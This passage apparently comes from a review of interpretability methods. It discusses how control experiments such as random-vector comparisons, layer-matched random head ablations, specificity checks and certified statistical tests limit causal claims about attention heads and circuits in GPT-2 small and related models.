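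Wessel also averaged the output of each of 29 heads over prompts with ten examples, then summed the averages into one vector for each rule. Adding this vector to the residual stream of prompts without examples raised accuracy on the ABA rule to 86 per cent. Random vectors of the same length gave 0.5 per cent, so the vector's size alone doesn't explain the gain. But Wessel multiplied the rule vector by 25, and the comparison with random vectors doesn't show whether adding such a large vector works through a pathway that is normally inactive.

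Huang's study of GPT-2 small shows how controls can limit a claim. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on copying in half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in random sets of five. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where ablations may do more general damage, so Huang also drew random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. The average for those sets was 0.051. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

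In GPT-2 small, the heads failed a further control for whether they matter to copying in particular. Huang subtracted the damage that the same ablations did to addition. Ablating the chosen heads still damaged copying more than ablating random heads did, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that ablating the heads has a real effect, but that the effect may not be specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the heads passed this control too.

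Leavitt and Morcos suggest a stricter standard, that a hypothesis should predict the size of an effect as well as its existence. If neurons that detect curves matter for recognizing round objects, ablating them should impair performance in proportion to how selective they are, and mainly on images of round objects. Hase and colleagues applied this kind of test to causal tracing by checking whether facts with stronger traces were easier to edit.

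As a safeguard, Lin and Liu want papers to name the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds statistical guarantees that remain valid when researchers watch the results as they come in or steer the tests towards suspected failures. In trials that included indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, it also identified apparent differences between methods that the data did not support. Neither measure would reveal a redundant component that a study never tests. Finding one requires removing components together, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.
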